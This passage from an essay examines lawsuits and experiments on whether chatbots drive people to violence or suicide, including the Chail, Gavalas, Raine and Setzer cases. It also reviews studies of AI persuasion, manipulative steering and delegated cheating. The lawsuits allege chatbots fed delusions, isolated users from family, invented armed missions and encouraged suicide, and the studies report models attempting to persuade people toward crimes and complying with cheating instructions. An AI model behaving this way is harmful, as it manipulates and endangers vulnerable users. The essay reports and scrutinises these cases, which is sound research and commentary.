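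The Minnesota judges also did not need to find that Melchert-Dinkel had overpowered anyone's will. Four days before he died, Drybrough had told Melchert-Dinkel that he was scared and not ready, and he may have remained able to choose until the end. The court could still hold Melchert-Dinkel responsible because he had intentionally helped a vulnerable man to die. In 1963, the high court of Massachusetts had similarly upheld the manslaughter convictions of two men whose friend died while playing Russian roulette with them. They had not forced him to play, and the court said it would not have mattered if they had never suggested the game.

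## Chatbots named in killings, attacks and suicides

Carter and Melchert-Dinkel could be tried for what they wrote. In a growing number of cases the messages came from a chatbot, which can't be tried, so families have sued the company that made it. Most public information about these cases comes from the families' complaints, which their lawyers write to win the case. The main exception is a British case in which the judge who sentenced a man for trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II heard six days of psychiatric evidence and made findings about when the plan began.

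### Three roles a chatbot can play

A chatbot can supply information, such as how to avoid the police. It can endorse an intention or delusion the user already had. It can also be the source of the intention, by proposing an act the user had not considered. A single conversation may include all three.

Dangerous information was a problem long before chatbots. McHugh describes James Perry, a street preacher who had never killed anyone until he murdered three people in 1993, following at least 20 instructions from a manual for contract killers. He did it because the father of one of the victims had hired him. Information can make a killing easier or more likely to succeed without giving anybody a reason to kill.

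Chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, a habit known as *sycophancy*, so they easily endorse what users say. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) compares this with the effect of the film *Taxi Driver* on John Hinckley, who shot President Ronald Reagan to impress one of its actresses. Unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot adjusts its replies to each user and may confirm whatever that person already fears. Allen expects chatbots to push people towards violence very rarely, though more often than films do. That seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much more often.

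Origination, where the chatbot introduces the idea of violence, would be the best evidence that words alone can make people commit it. Origination is hard to establish because it requires a full transcript and some knowledge of what the user wanted before the transcript starts. For example, a lawsuit filed in Texas in December 2024 concerned Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. One of its bots allegedly suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The idea of killing came from the bot if he had complained only about the limits, but the bot was endorsing his own idea if he had already talked about killing them.

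### A plan older than the chatbot

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when the officer told him to. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act.

Chail had created a companion named Sarai on the Replika app. RNZ (2023) reported that they exchanged more than 5,000 messages and chatted almost every night between 8 and 22 December. Gizmodo wrote that his chatbot girlfriend had encouraged him to assassinate the Queen, and reported the prosecution's claim that he had not decided to act until he told Sarai his thoughts.

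The dates in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) make that claim hard to believe. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had come up with the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where British-led troops had killed Indian civilians. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get close to the Royal Family. He searched online for the Queen's Christmas arrangements in September, bought the crossbow on 9 November and did not join Replika until 2 December.

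Chail's accounts of himself were unreliable. He may have rewritten parts of his journal, and he later told another psychiatrist that he had exaggerated how long he had been planning. But even his shorter estimate of two to three months would mean he began planning before he met Sarai, and the date of the crossbow order does not depend on his memory.

Two of the three psychiatrists thought Chail had been psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. The third, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed. Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas and thought the psychosis could have begun in September at the earliest. He found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that the illness did not cause it.

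Sarai endorsed the plan but did not originate it. When Chail asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it told him that would be all right. It also agreed that they would be united after his death, which he later called quite a big motivating factor. One psychiatrist thought that loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to such encouragement. Even the prosecution's psychiatrist thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions.

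Sarai's messages may have helped to stop Chail as well as to send him to Windsor. Earlier in December the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and gave himself up. He faced a long sentence and so had an obvious reason to claim a change of heart, but Hilliard accepted that this was why he had abandoned the plan.

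How much of what Chail experienced as Sarai came from the app is also unclear. He had heard a female voice since childhood and believed that it and the app were the same person. He continued to experience Sarai in hospital, until some time after he started taking antipsychotic medication. Hardrup had also seen and heard his guardian spirit when Nielsen was not there. For both men, the outside voice had become part of an inner one, whose words would not appear in any transcript.

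Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital. Replika's maker was not on trial, so the judge did not have to decide whether the company was at fault.

### Suspicion of a mother and a husband

In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man from Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He believed she had spied on him and tried to poison him. According to Allen, a companion Soelberg called Bobby allegedly fed this paranoia. Bobby was a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

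Fortune (2026) reports that a wrongful death suit against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft followed in December. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Adams's heirs allege ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Nobody disputes that Soelberg killed her, but the chatbot's role is still an allegation.

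That allegation describes two different roles. A chatbot can intensify a delusion only if it already exists, so the first part alleges endorsement. Directing the delusion at a particular person would be closer to origination, because a paranoid man may fear many people without attacking any of them. At the Salpêtrière, Blanche Wittman refused to "poison" Mr G. until her hypnotist gave her a grievance against him. The most important question is therefore whether ChatGPT accused Soelberg's mother before he did.

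The same uncertainty affects a suit that a North Carolina man brought against OpenAI in autumn 2026. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* says the suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The man alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that ChatGPT then allegedly produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it.

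If this is accurate, the chatbot endorsed her beliefs and supplied information. It is unclear from the allegation whether she asked for a plan or ChatGPT offered one. Her husband calls her beliefs delusions, but he is unlikely to describe himself as abusive. A court would have to find out what the marriage was like before deciding how far the chatbot had distorted her view of it.

A lawsuit over the death of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother from Alabama, also involves GPT-4o. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she began using ChatGPT for emails and expenses in December 2024 and died in June 2025. Her family alleges that the chatbot encouraged her to believe she was a prophet, even after she told it she had been in hospital for her mental health and was worried she was delusional. OpenAI did not reply to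 Dupré's request for comment.

Madison was evidently ill, but if her family's account is right, she was still checking her own beliefs, and ChatGPT gave her the wrong answer when she did. That answer could have influenced her greatly despite her illness, because she had not yet made up her mind. However, her case is a suicide, and people kill themselves for different reasons than they kill others.

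### The missions to Miami

The most detailed allegation that a chatbot came up with a violent plan concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. He started using Google's chatbot Gemini for shopping, writing and travel planning in August 2025 and killed himself on 2 October. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes his description of a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide".

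Joel Gavalas had found chat logs on his son's computer that ran to about 2,000 printed pages. The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts and the complaint, and *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that Jonathan at first talked about problems with his wife, and Gemini responded sympathetically. They then discussed whether AI could be sentient. He switched to a voice version that responds to the emotion in a speaker's voice, and Gemini began to call him its husband.

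By September, according to the complaint, Gemini had told him that it needed a robot body to be with him and that federal agents were watching him. On 29 September he drove to a storage centre near Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck that was supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) quotes Gemini's instructions to destroy the vehicle and any witnesses and to make it look like an accident. No truck came, so he went home. Two days later he went back for a medical mannequin that Gemini said was its body, but the door code it had given him did not work.

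These missions fit the route to control that Orne called a falsified picture of reality. Gavalas acted fairly sensibly for a man who believed his wife was trapped in a warehouse. Jay Edelson, the lawyer for the Gavalas family and for Adams's heirs, thinks the real addresses helped convince Gavalas, since an empty lot might have shown him the story was false.

The students in Sydney trusted an experimenter to keep everyone safe, but Gavalas had no such reassurance. He also went further than Delboeuf's J., who refused to fire at robbers she could not see. But unlike J., he never had to decide whether to attack someone. There was no truck, so nobody knows whether he would have attacked a driver.

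Google says the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The company also says its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but are not perfect. The transcripts partly support Google's account. Jargon reports that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model playing a fictional role, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story always resumed.

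The complaint quotes a different exchange, from August, in which Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing. Gemini allegedly answered no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". Both accounts could be true, since 2,000 pages could contain both reminders and denials. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* notes that the complaint does not include full transcripts or context, so outsiders cannot tell which was more typical. Even frequent reminders would not help much if Gemini immediately returned to the mission afterwards.

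His father said that he had no known mental health problems, but his wife wanted a divorce and the couple had stopped paying their mortgage. Police had also arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic battery, to which he pleaded not guilty. Chow adds that the police affidavit mentioned a "prior history of domestic violence". He may have been readier to use force than most people, but there is no sign that he had thought of ambushing a truck before he started using Gemini.

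It is less clear who started the romance. According to the complaint, the chatbot took on a persona that Gavalas had not asked for, but he named it Xia. He probably contributed to the story in other ways too, and only the full logs would show who first mentioned a robot body or weapons. If the published extracts are representative, the missions came from Gemini, and this case passes the added-influence test more clearly than any other chatbot case.

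After the missions failed, Gemini allegedly told him that they could be together only if he left his body behind. He repeatedly wrote that he was afraid to die and worried about his family. In their last conversation, Gemini directed him to a hotline a couple of times but also allegedly encouraged him to continue. Like Carter's reported order to Roy, the alleged encouragement came when he was frightened and undecided.

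Gavalas went from travel tips to armed missions in about seven weeks. His messages triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags within Google in five weeks, according to the complaint, but Google never restricted his account. Google had given Gemini an automatic memory of past chats that August. Miranda Bogen, who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Chow that safeguards seem to weaken as conversations get longer.

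### Separating users from their families

Nielsen had Hardrup cut off contact with everyone else, and several families allege that chatbots did something similar. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign agent. Shortly before Gavalas died, he quit the job he shared with his father and stopped talking to him.

The best-known example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had started using for schoolwork. McHugh reports that ChatGPT encouraged him to seek support at first but eventually stopped. When he said his brother was his best friend, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. He later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his parents might notice it and stop him. ChatGPT told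 him not to, and he followed its advice.

OpenAI argued that it was not liable because Adam had "misused" the chatbot. He was already depressed, so ChatGPT did not cause his despair. But in the exchange about his parents, he was looking for a way to be stopped, and the chatbot's replies allegedly discouraged him from seeking one. This may have mattered more than any agreement with his dark thoughts.

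A suit filed on 4 November 2026 makes a similar claim about a 13-year-old girl. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the lawyers who brought the case, alleges that Gemini coached her to hide her distress from her family. By March 2026 she was sending and receiving thousands of messages a month on a school-issued laptop. Her lawyers describe her as previously well adjusted, which their case requires them to prove.

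### The banned account in British Columbia

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in a remote part of British Columbia, then killed herself. It was one of the worst school shootings in Canadian history. O'Brien reports that OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities" and banned it. She got around the ban by opening a second account.

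OpenAI said it had considered telling the police. According to McHugh, about a dozen employees had urged their supervisors to do so because they thought the user's queries about gun violence amounted to a credible threat, but the company's leaders decided that the queries did not meet its criteria. McHugh asked OpenAI how it decides what counts as a credible threat and received no answer.

None of this indicates that ChatGPT suggested the attack to her. Judging by the reason for the ban, she seems to have had the intention already, though the conversations may have strengthened it. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI had a warning eight months before the shooting and did not pass it on. A call to the police might have prevented the attack even if the chatbot's words had no influence on her, so the shooting is poor evidence about the power of persuasion, however serious OpenAI's mistake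 may have been.

### How many deaths?

Published totals differ widely because they count different things.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McHugh | At least 12 suicides, two murders and a mass shooting | Cases in which someone has cited a chatbot as a cause or contributing factor |
| A public database that McHugh cites | 19 deaths | Deaths connected to AI use from January 2025 to July 2026 |
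| Dupré | More than two dozen lawsuits | Suits over harm from ChatGPT, including psychological and financial harm |
| Tom's Guide | 10 homicides | Killings that ChatGPT has allegedly abetted in under two years, as of November 2026 |

The first two totals come from the same article but do not obviously agree. Twelve suicides, two murders with one victim each and eight people shot in Canada would make 22 deaths, not 19. Part of the difference may be that McHugh's list has no starting date, while the database begins in 2025. The database would therefore leave out Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. It may also count a mass shooting differently.

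The ten homicides counted by Tom's Guide include at least one attempt, because the tenth is the North Carolina case, in which the husband survived and sued. The total could be made up of him, Adams and the eight people killed in Canada. If so, it covers three incidents and is not the large increase it appears to be on two murders and a mass shooting.

The number of lawsuits can't settle the matter either, because some suits are about lost money or damaged reputations, and some deaths never lead to a suit. All four totals count cases in which a chatbot was involved, and none estimates how many of these people would have died anyway, so they can't replace a comparison with ordinary rates of suicide and violence.

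### Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She alleged that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had sent her son sexual messages and eventually encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Her claims included negligence and a defective product. Insurance Journal reported that she also wanted the court to order warnings that the service was unsuitable for minors.

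Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protected the conversations. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes the company's argument that Garcia's demands would violate the right of millions of users "to engage in and receive protected speech". Google said it had played no part in the boy's death.

The word "receive" matters because a chatbot presumably has no rights of its own. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh developed this point in a brief supporting Character.AI. He told McHugh about a 1965 case in which the activist Corliss Lamont sued the postmaster general over foreign mail that the government had classed as communist propaganda. The Supreme Court ruled for Lamont, giving Americans a right to receive information as well as send it. On this view, a ruling against a chatbot's words restricts the people who want to read them.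 Volokh also worries that restrictions would interfere with legitimate uses of the technology.

Volokh's concern is reasonable. A company that has to pay damages after one terrible conversation may stop its chatbot from discussing suicide or violence with anyone, including novelists and people who need to talk. But Lamont was an adult who wanted to receive his mail, while Garcia complained about a service that kept up a sexual relationship with a child. A court could require a chatbot to stop playing a character when a child mentions suicide without deciding which ideas adults may read.

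In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. Benzinga's *Google And Character.AI Sued After Teen Dies* reports that she thought the companies had failed to show that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. The ruling was a defeat for the free speech defence, but it only let the case go ahead and did not establish that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. The companies settled in January 2026 (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026), so no jury weighed the evidence. Fortune reports that the filings contained no admission of liability.

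Google made a related argument in May 2026, when it asked the judge to dismiss the Gavalas suit. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argued that the complaint criticises Gemini's design but is really about what Gemini said, and that product liability claims about words have consistently failed. This is partly true, since words sent Gavalas to Miami. But the complaint also says that Google did nothing about 38 flags, and suspending an account would not require a court to ban any idea.

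### Does coercion need intent?

Edelson describes what happened to Raine as "essentially more like coercion", because the chatbot validated and intensified his thoughts until he did something he would not otherwise have done. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults, told McHugh that coercion legally requires intent, which AI currently cannot have.

Kunz's objection is a good reason to avoid the word, but it doesn't answer most of the lawsuits. The families mostly allege manipulation and deception instead, claiming that chatbots flattered users, lied to them and turned them against their relatives. The defendants are companies, and a plaintiff can prove negligence without showing that anyone meant to cause harm. Even Carter's manslaughter conviction required only recklessness.

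Plaintiffs do have to show that the company owed the user a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty helped cause the death. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no court rulings yet establish what chatbot developers owe their users, including whether they must raise an alarm. Causation may be just as difficult to prove. OpenAI can point to Raine's depression, and Google to Gavalas's failing marriage, much as Brouardel pointed to Bompard's character.

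Minnesota's distinction between instructions and encouragement would be hard to apply to the missions that Gemini allegedly invented for Gavalas. The missions were instructions, but he had not asked for them, and they would have been useless to anyone who did not already believe the story.

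## Experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

The families suing chatbot makers cannot show what their relatives would have done without the chatbot. Experimenters can come closer to showing this by randomly assigning who talks to an AI and comparing the groups. But like the hypnosis researchers, they can ask only for safe acts, so the same questions arise about whether participants believed anyone would be harmed, whether the comparison group faced the same pressure, and whether another person or a printed page would have worked just as well.

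### Gemini against a set of cards

Akbulut and colleagues published the widest-ranging test in March 2026. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in nine studies that covered public policy, investing and health in each country.

Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, their view on an issue such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. About a third of them then turned over six cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. Under *explicit steering*, Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt. Under *non-explicit steering*, Gemini had a similar hidden goal but no instructions about manipulation, and it was told not to deceive anyone or make things up.

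Participants then rated their view again and got a chance to act on it. They could commit in principle by signing a petition or asking to talk to a financial or health adviser. They could also commit money by donating part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, staking an extra dollar on their investment plan, or spending some of their bonus on a few days' supply of a supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants this only at the end.

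The table shows the percentage of people in each group who changed their view or acted, calculated from the researchers' counts. The first three rows show the percentage of people who started neutral or on the favoured side and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The next three rows cover people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, non-explicit steering | Gemini, explicit steering |
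|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view: policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Strengthened view: finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Strengthened view: health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Switched sides: policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Switched sides: finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Switched sides: health | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Signed the petition: policy | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Asked for an adviser: finance | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Asked for an adviser: health | 20 | 21 | 21 |
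| Donated: policy | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Staked the extra bonus: finance | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Paid for the supplement: health | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Gemini had its largest effect in finance. With explicit steering, 49 per cent of people strengthened their preference for a fund, about three times the 17 per cent who did so with the cards. The odds were 4.76 times as high. In public policy, the odds of switching sides were 2.10 times as high and the odds of signing the petition were 1.34 times as high. The small rise in donations could easily be due to chance.

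In health, the cards did about as well as Gemini. Explicit steering got more people to switch supplements, but non-explicit steering strengthened people's views less than the cards did, and neither version had a clear effect on what people did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it dull on medical topics, since participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The health cards also looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, which made them harder for Gemini to beat.

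Unlike the participants who talked to Gemini, those who read cards had nobody answering their objections or pressing them for five rounds. The difference in results therefore includes the other effects of a conversation, such as extra information, attention and time, as well as any manipulation. The studies had no group that talked to a human persuader, so they can't show whether any of this was specific to AI.

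The actions are also weaker evidence of influence than they look. Participants always saw the petition that matched their final opinion. If Gemini turned more people against facial recognition, more people would see the petition against it, and it would get some extra signatures even if Gemini had no further effect on their willingness to act. In the finance studies, anyone who staked the bonus on their own plan counted as acting, whichever fund Gemini had recommended, and Americans could lose at most 50 cents on this bet. Talking the plan over may simply have made people more confident in it.

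Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. In the policy and health studies, they were more willing to sign up or pay but less likely to strengthen their views. These differences suggest that results from one country may not hold in another, but they do not show that Gemini influenced Indians more, because the comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who only read cards.

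### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues distinguished *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result. To measure propensity, they used another AI model to check Gemini's messages from the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions.

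Under explicit steering, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's messages contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Yet both changed people's views and behaviour to about the same extent. Explicit steering got 49 per cent of opponents to switch sides and non-explicit steering got 46 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that both versions of Gemini could make the same ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. Some manipulative cues may also backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded in those where Gemini blamed another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. But these are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

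The cue counts are also rough. The AI judge was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. Such errors would make any real link between manipulation and its effects look weaker.

Explicit steering did work better in a few cases, so manipulation is sometimes useful. In finance it strengthened more people's views, and in health it did better on both measures of belief. But how often a model uses manipulative phrases may be a poor guide to how persuasive it is, so a safety test that only counts them would miss very persuasive models that rarely use them.

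### Facts, and things that look like facts

In a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's views about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

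Unlike Akbulut and colleagues, they compared a conversation with a written message by the same model. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. The written messages still achieved most of the effect of a conversation.

The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques from the persuasion literature, did worse than no strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

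Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. But the models were given only details such as a person's age, politics and stated reasons for a view. A companion chatbot that has exchanged thousands of messages with someone has far more information, and this experiment does not show what it could do with it.

Extra training for persuasion made a bigger difference. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model, which anybody could run cheaply, from about 6 points to 9. That made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

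Persuasive models were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make up information did not. More likely, a model that makes a great many claims runs out of accurate ones.

Demand characteristics could explain part of these results. Participants rated the same statement before and after a conversation that plainly pushed in one direction, and some may have changed their answer to be agreeable. However, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, which is hard to explain by politeness alone. The models probably changed some minds in the way a well-read debater would, but nothing in the results resembles a hypnotist's power over a subject.

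### Will a model argue for murder?

Researchers can test whether an AI would try to talk people into mass murder, though no ethics committee would let them test whether it could succeed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced a test called the Attempt to Persuade Eval. One AI model is instructed to persuade a user of a statement, a second plays a user who disagrees, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless matters of taste to 100 that urge the user to commit crimes such as torture and human trafficking.

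GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with those 100 crimes, but when the researchers told it to persuade somebody else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30 per cent of cases, while a few models, such as OpenAI's o3, nearly always refused.

Results had changed by February 2026, when *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people to commit these crimes, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Gemini still tried 75 per cent of the time when given a plainer instruction, and a setting that made it reason for longer cut its rate from about 90 per cent to 25 per cent. Companies can evidently train models to refuse, but newer models are not always safer.

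These results show only what models tend to write, not how it affects people, because the users were simulated. A model may also behave differently with a simulated user than with a real one. In Google DeepMind's simulations, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of its messages when explicitly steered to do so, about twice the rate with real people, though the simulations also allowed harsher instructions. Because the test tells the model what to argue for, it is good evidence of what a recruiter for a terrorist group could get a model to write, but poor evidence of whether a chatbot would come up with a violent mission by itself, as Gemini allegedly did for Jonathan Gavalas.

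Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on people, so it should be possible to tell whether its increased propensity made it more effective. In its safety report on the model, Google said it had seen no evidence of this. Kowal and colleagues point out that on one measure the average odds of people changing sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the estimates were too uncertain to show a significant difference. They think Gemini 3 Pro was probably more persuasive. That goes a little beyond what such noisy figures can support, but they are right that Google's result is not evidence that nothing changed.

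### Advice to cheat

Lying for money is one of the few kinds of misconduct that researchers can safely let people commit. In the usual experiment, participants roll a die in private, report the number, and are paid more for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5 across a large group.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave 1,817 people this task and paid them up to £3. Some first read advice that encouraged honesty or dishonesty. Other participants wrote half of this advice, and GPT-J, a small language model, primitive by current standards, generated the rest.

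People who got no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them were already cheating. The average was 4.59 after dishonest advice from the AI and 4.58 after dishonest advice from a person. Honest advice from either made no detectable difference. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce its effect.

This experiment meets the hypnosis researchers' standards better than most. The AI and human advice were similar in length and quality, the people who read them were in the same situation, and the misconduct was real, though minor. The advice led to more misconduct than there would have been without it, but a paragraph written by a stranger had as much effect as one written by the AI.

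Cheating on a die roll is also an act that people half want to commit. The dishonest advice matched their interests, while the honest advice went against them. People who read the dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable, which fits Orne's idea that a suggestion can work by providing an excuse. But they still mostly held themselves responsible. On a scale from 0 (they alone were responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), they averaged about 28 when the adviser was an AI and 27 when it was a person.

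A follow-up, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), looked at how others judge people who take such advice. The source of the advice affected how responsible people seemed for acting selfishly, but not how much others would pay to punish them.

### Convincing advice that changed nothing

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues used live conversations and larger sums. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others did not discuss it.

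People found the AI far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as much and gave more facts and reasons. But people who talked to the AI pledged an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those advised by a human and £30.40 for those given no advice. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

Nobody had told this AI to push users in any direction, so the experiment does not show that AI advice cannot change behaviour. The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model to split the money without a user to talk to, it gave the full £97 to charity in all twenty attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost exactly the same as the human advisers. An adviser that adapts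 to the user will rarely change a decision the user has already made, but it could make a bad decision feel justified.

Two smaller findings matter for other experiments. The more people felt that an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, so asking users whether they felt manipulated is a poor way to detect flattery. Although the researchers truthfully promised that there was no deception, only 64 per cent of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, so experimenters can hardly assume that participants will believe a staged crime is real.

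### Leaving the cheating to a machine

An AI can also make misconduct easier without persuading anyone, by doing it for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let people have a machine report their die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to write exact rules for the machine and so had to spell out any lie. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

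The last figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because any setting below full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and turning a dial one notch is not quite the same as lying. But the drop is too large to dismiss, and a second study found it too. People seem more willing to cheat when they can avoid saying, even to themselves, what they are asking for.

This effect probably came more from the vagueness of the dial than from the use of a machine. When people had to put their instructions in words, they did not clearly request more cheating from an AI than from a person. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a 2022 study of electric shocks, had a similar result. Participants who could choose freely ordered a robot to give a victim an average of 24.1 shocks out of a possible 60, and ordered a person to give 24.3.

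The greater difference was that about half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4 and three other models overwhelmingly complied. Köbis and colleagues could reduce the models' compliance with strongly worded prohibitions written for the particular task, but usually could not eliminate it. Using AI agents in place of human helpers may therefore remove a safeguard, because some people refuse, as the cook and the maintenance man in Mount Washington did when the caller told them what to do. Such obedience by AI is a real danger, but it is separate from the worry that AI will manipulate people by giving them orders.

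### Orders from a robot

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would obey a humanoid robot that told them to give electric shocks to a "student". A comparison group got the same orders from a human. The shocks were fake and stopped at 150 volts, as in other recent versions of Milgram's experiment. Two people in each group withdrew, according to the news service Science in Poland.

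Participants thus seem to have obeyed the robot almost as much as the professor. But they knew that a university had put the robot in charge, and they could trust the university to keep the student safe. If so, the robot's authority came from the people who ran the laboratory, much as the restaurant caller's came from the police. The experiment also compared only a robot's orders with a professor's, so it couldn't show how much the orders themselves added. That would have required a group who could choose the shocks for themselves, which Milgram had included.

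People sometimes obey robots less than they obey other people. SWPS University, where the same team works, reports another experiment in which people did harmless tasks under a robot or human supervisor. They obeyed the robot 63 per cent of the time and the human 75 per cent, and they worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot.

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, had pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on the experimenter's orders. The volunteers knew the harm was real because they felt the shocks too. Researchers could replace the experimenter with a chatbot and compare it with a person and with a printed sheet of instructions. This would be a much better test than a petition, although the victims would still have consented and nobody would be in danger.

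### Fifty cents is a long way from violence

None of these experiments comes close to testing whether an AI can make someone violent. The participants changed their ratings by a few points, signed a petition, risked 50 cents or lied about a die roll. Few people have strong reasons not to change their mind about facial recognition or switch investment funds, whereas most have strong reasons not to kill anybody. The positive results are therefore very weak evidence that the same methods would make someone violent.

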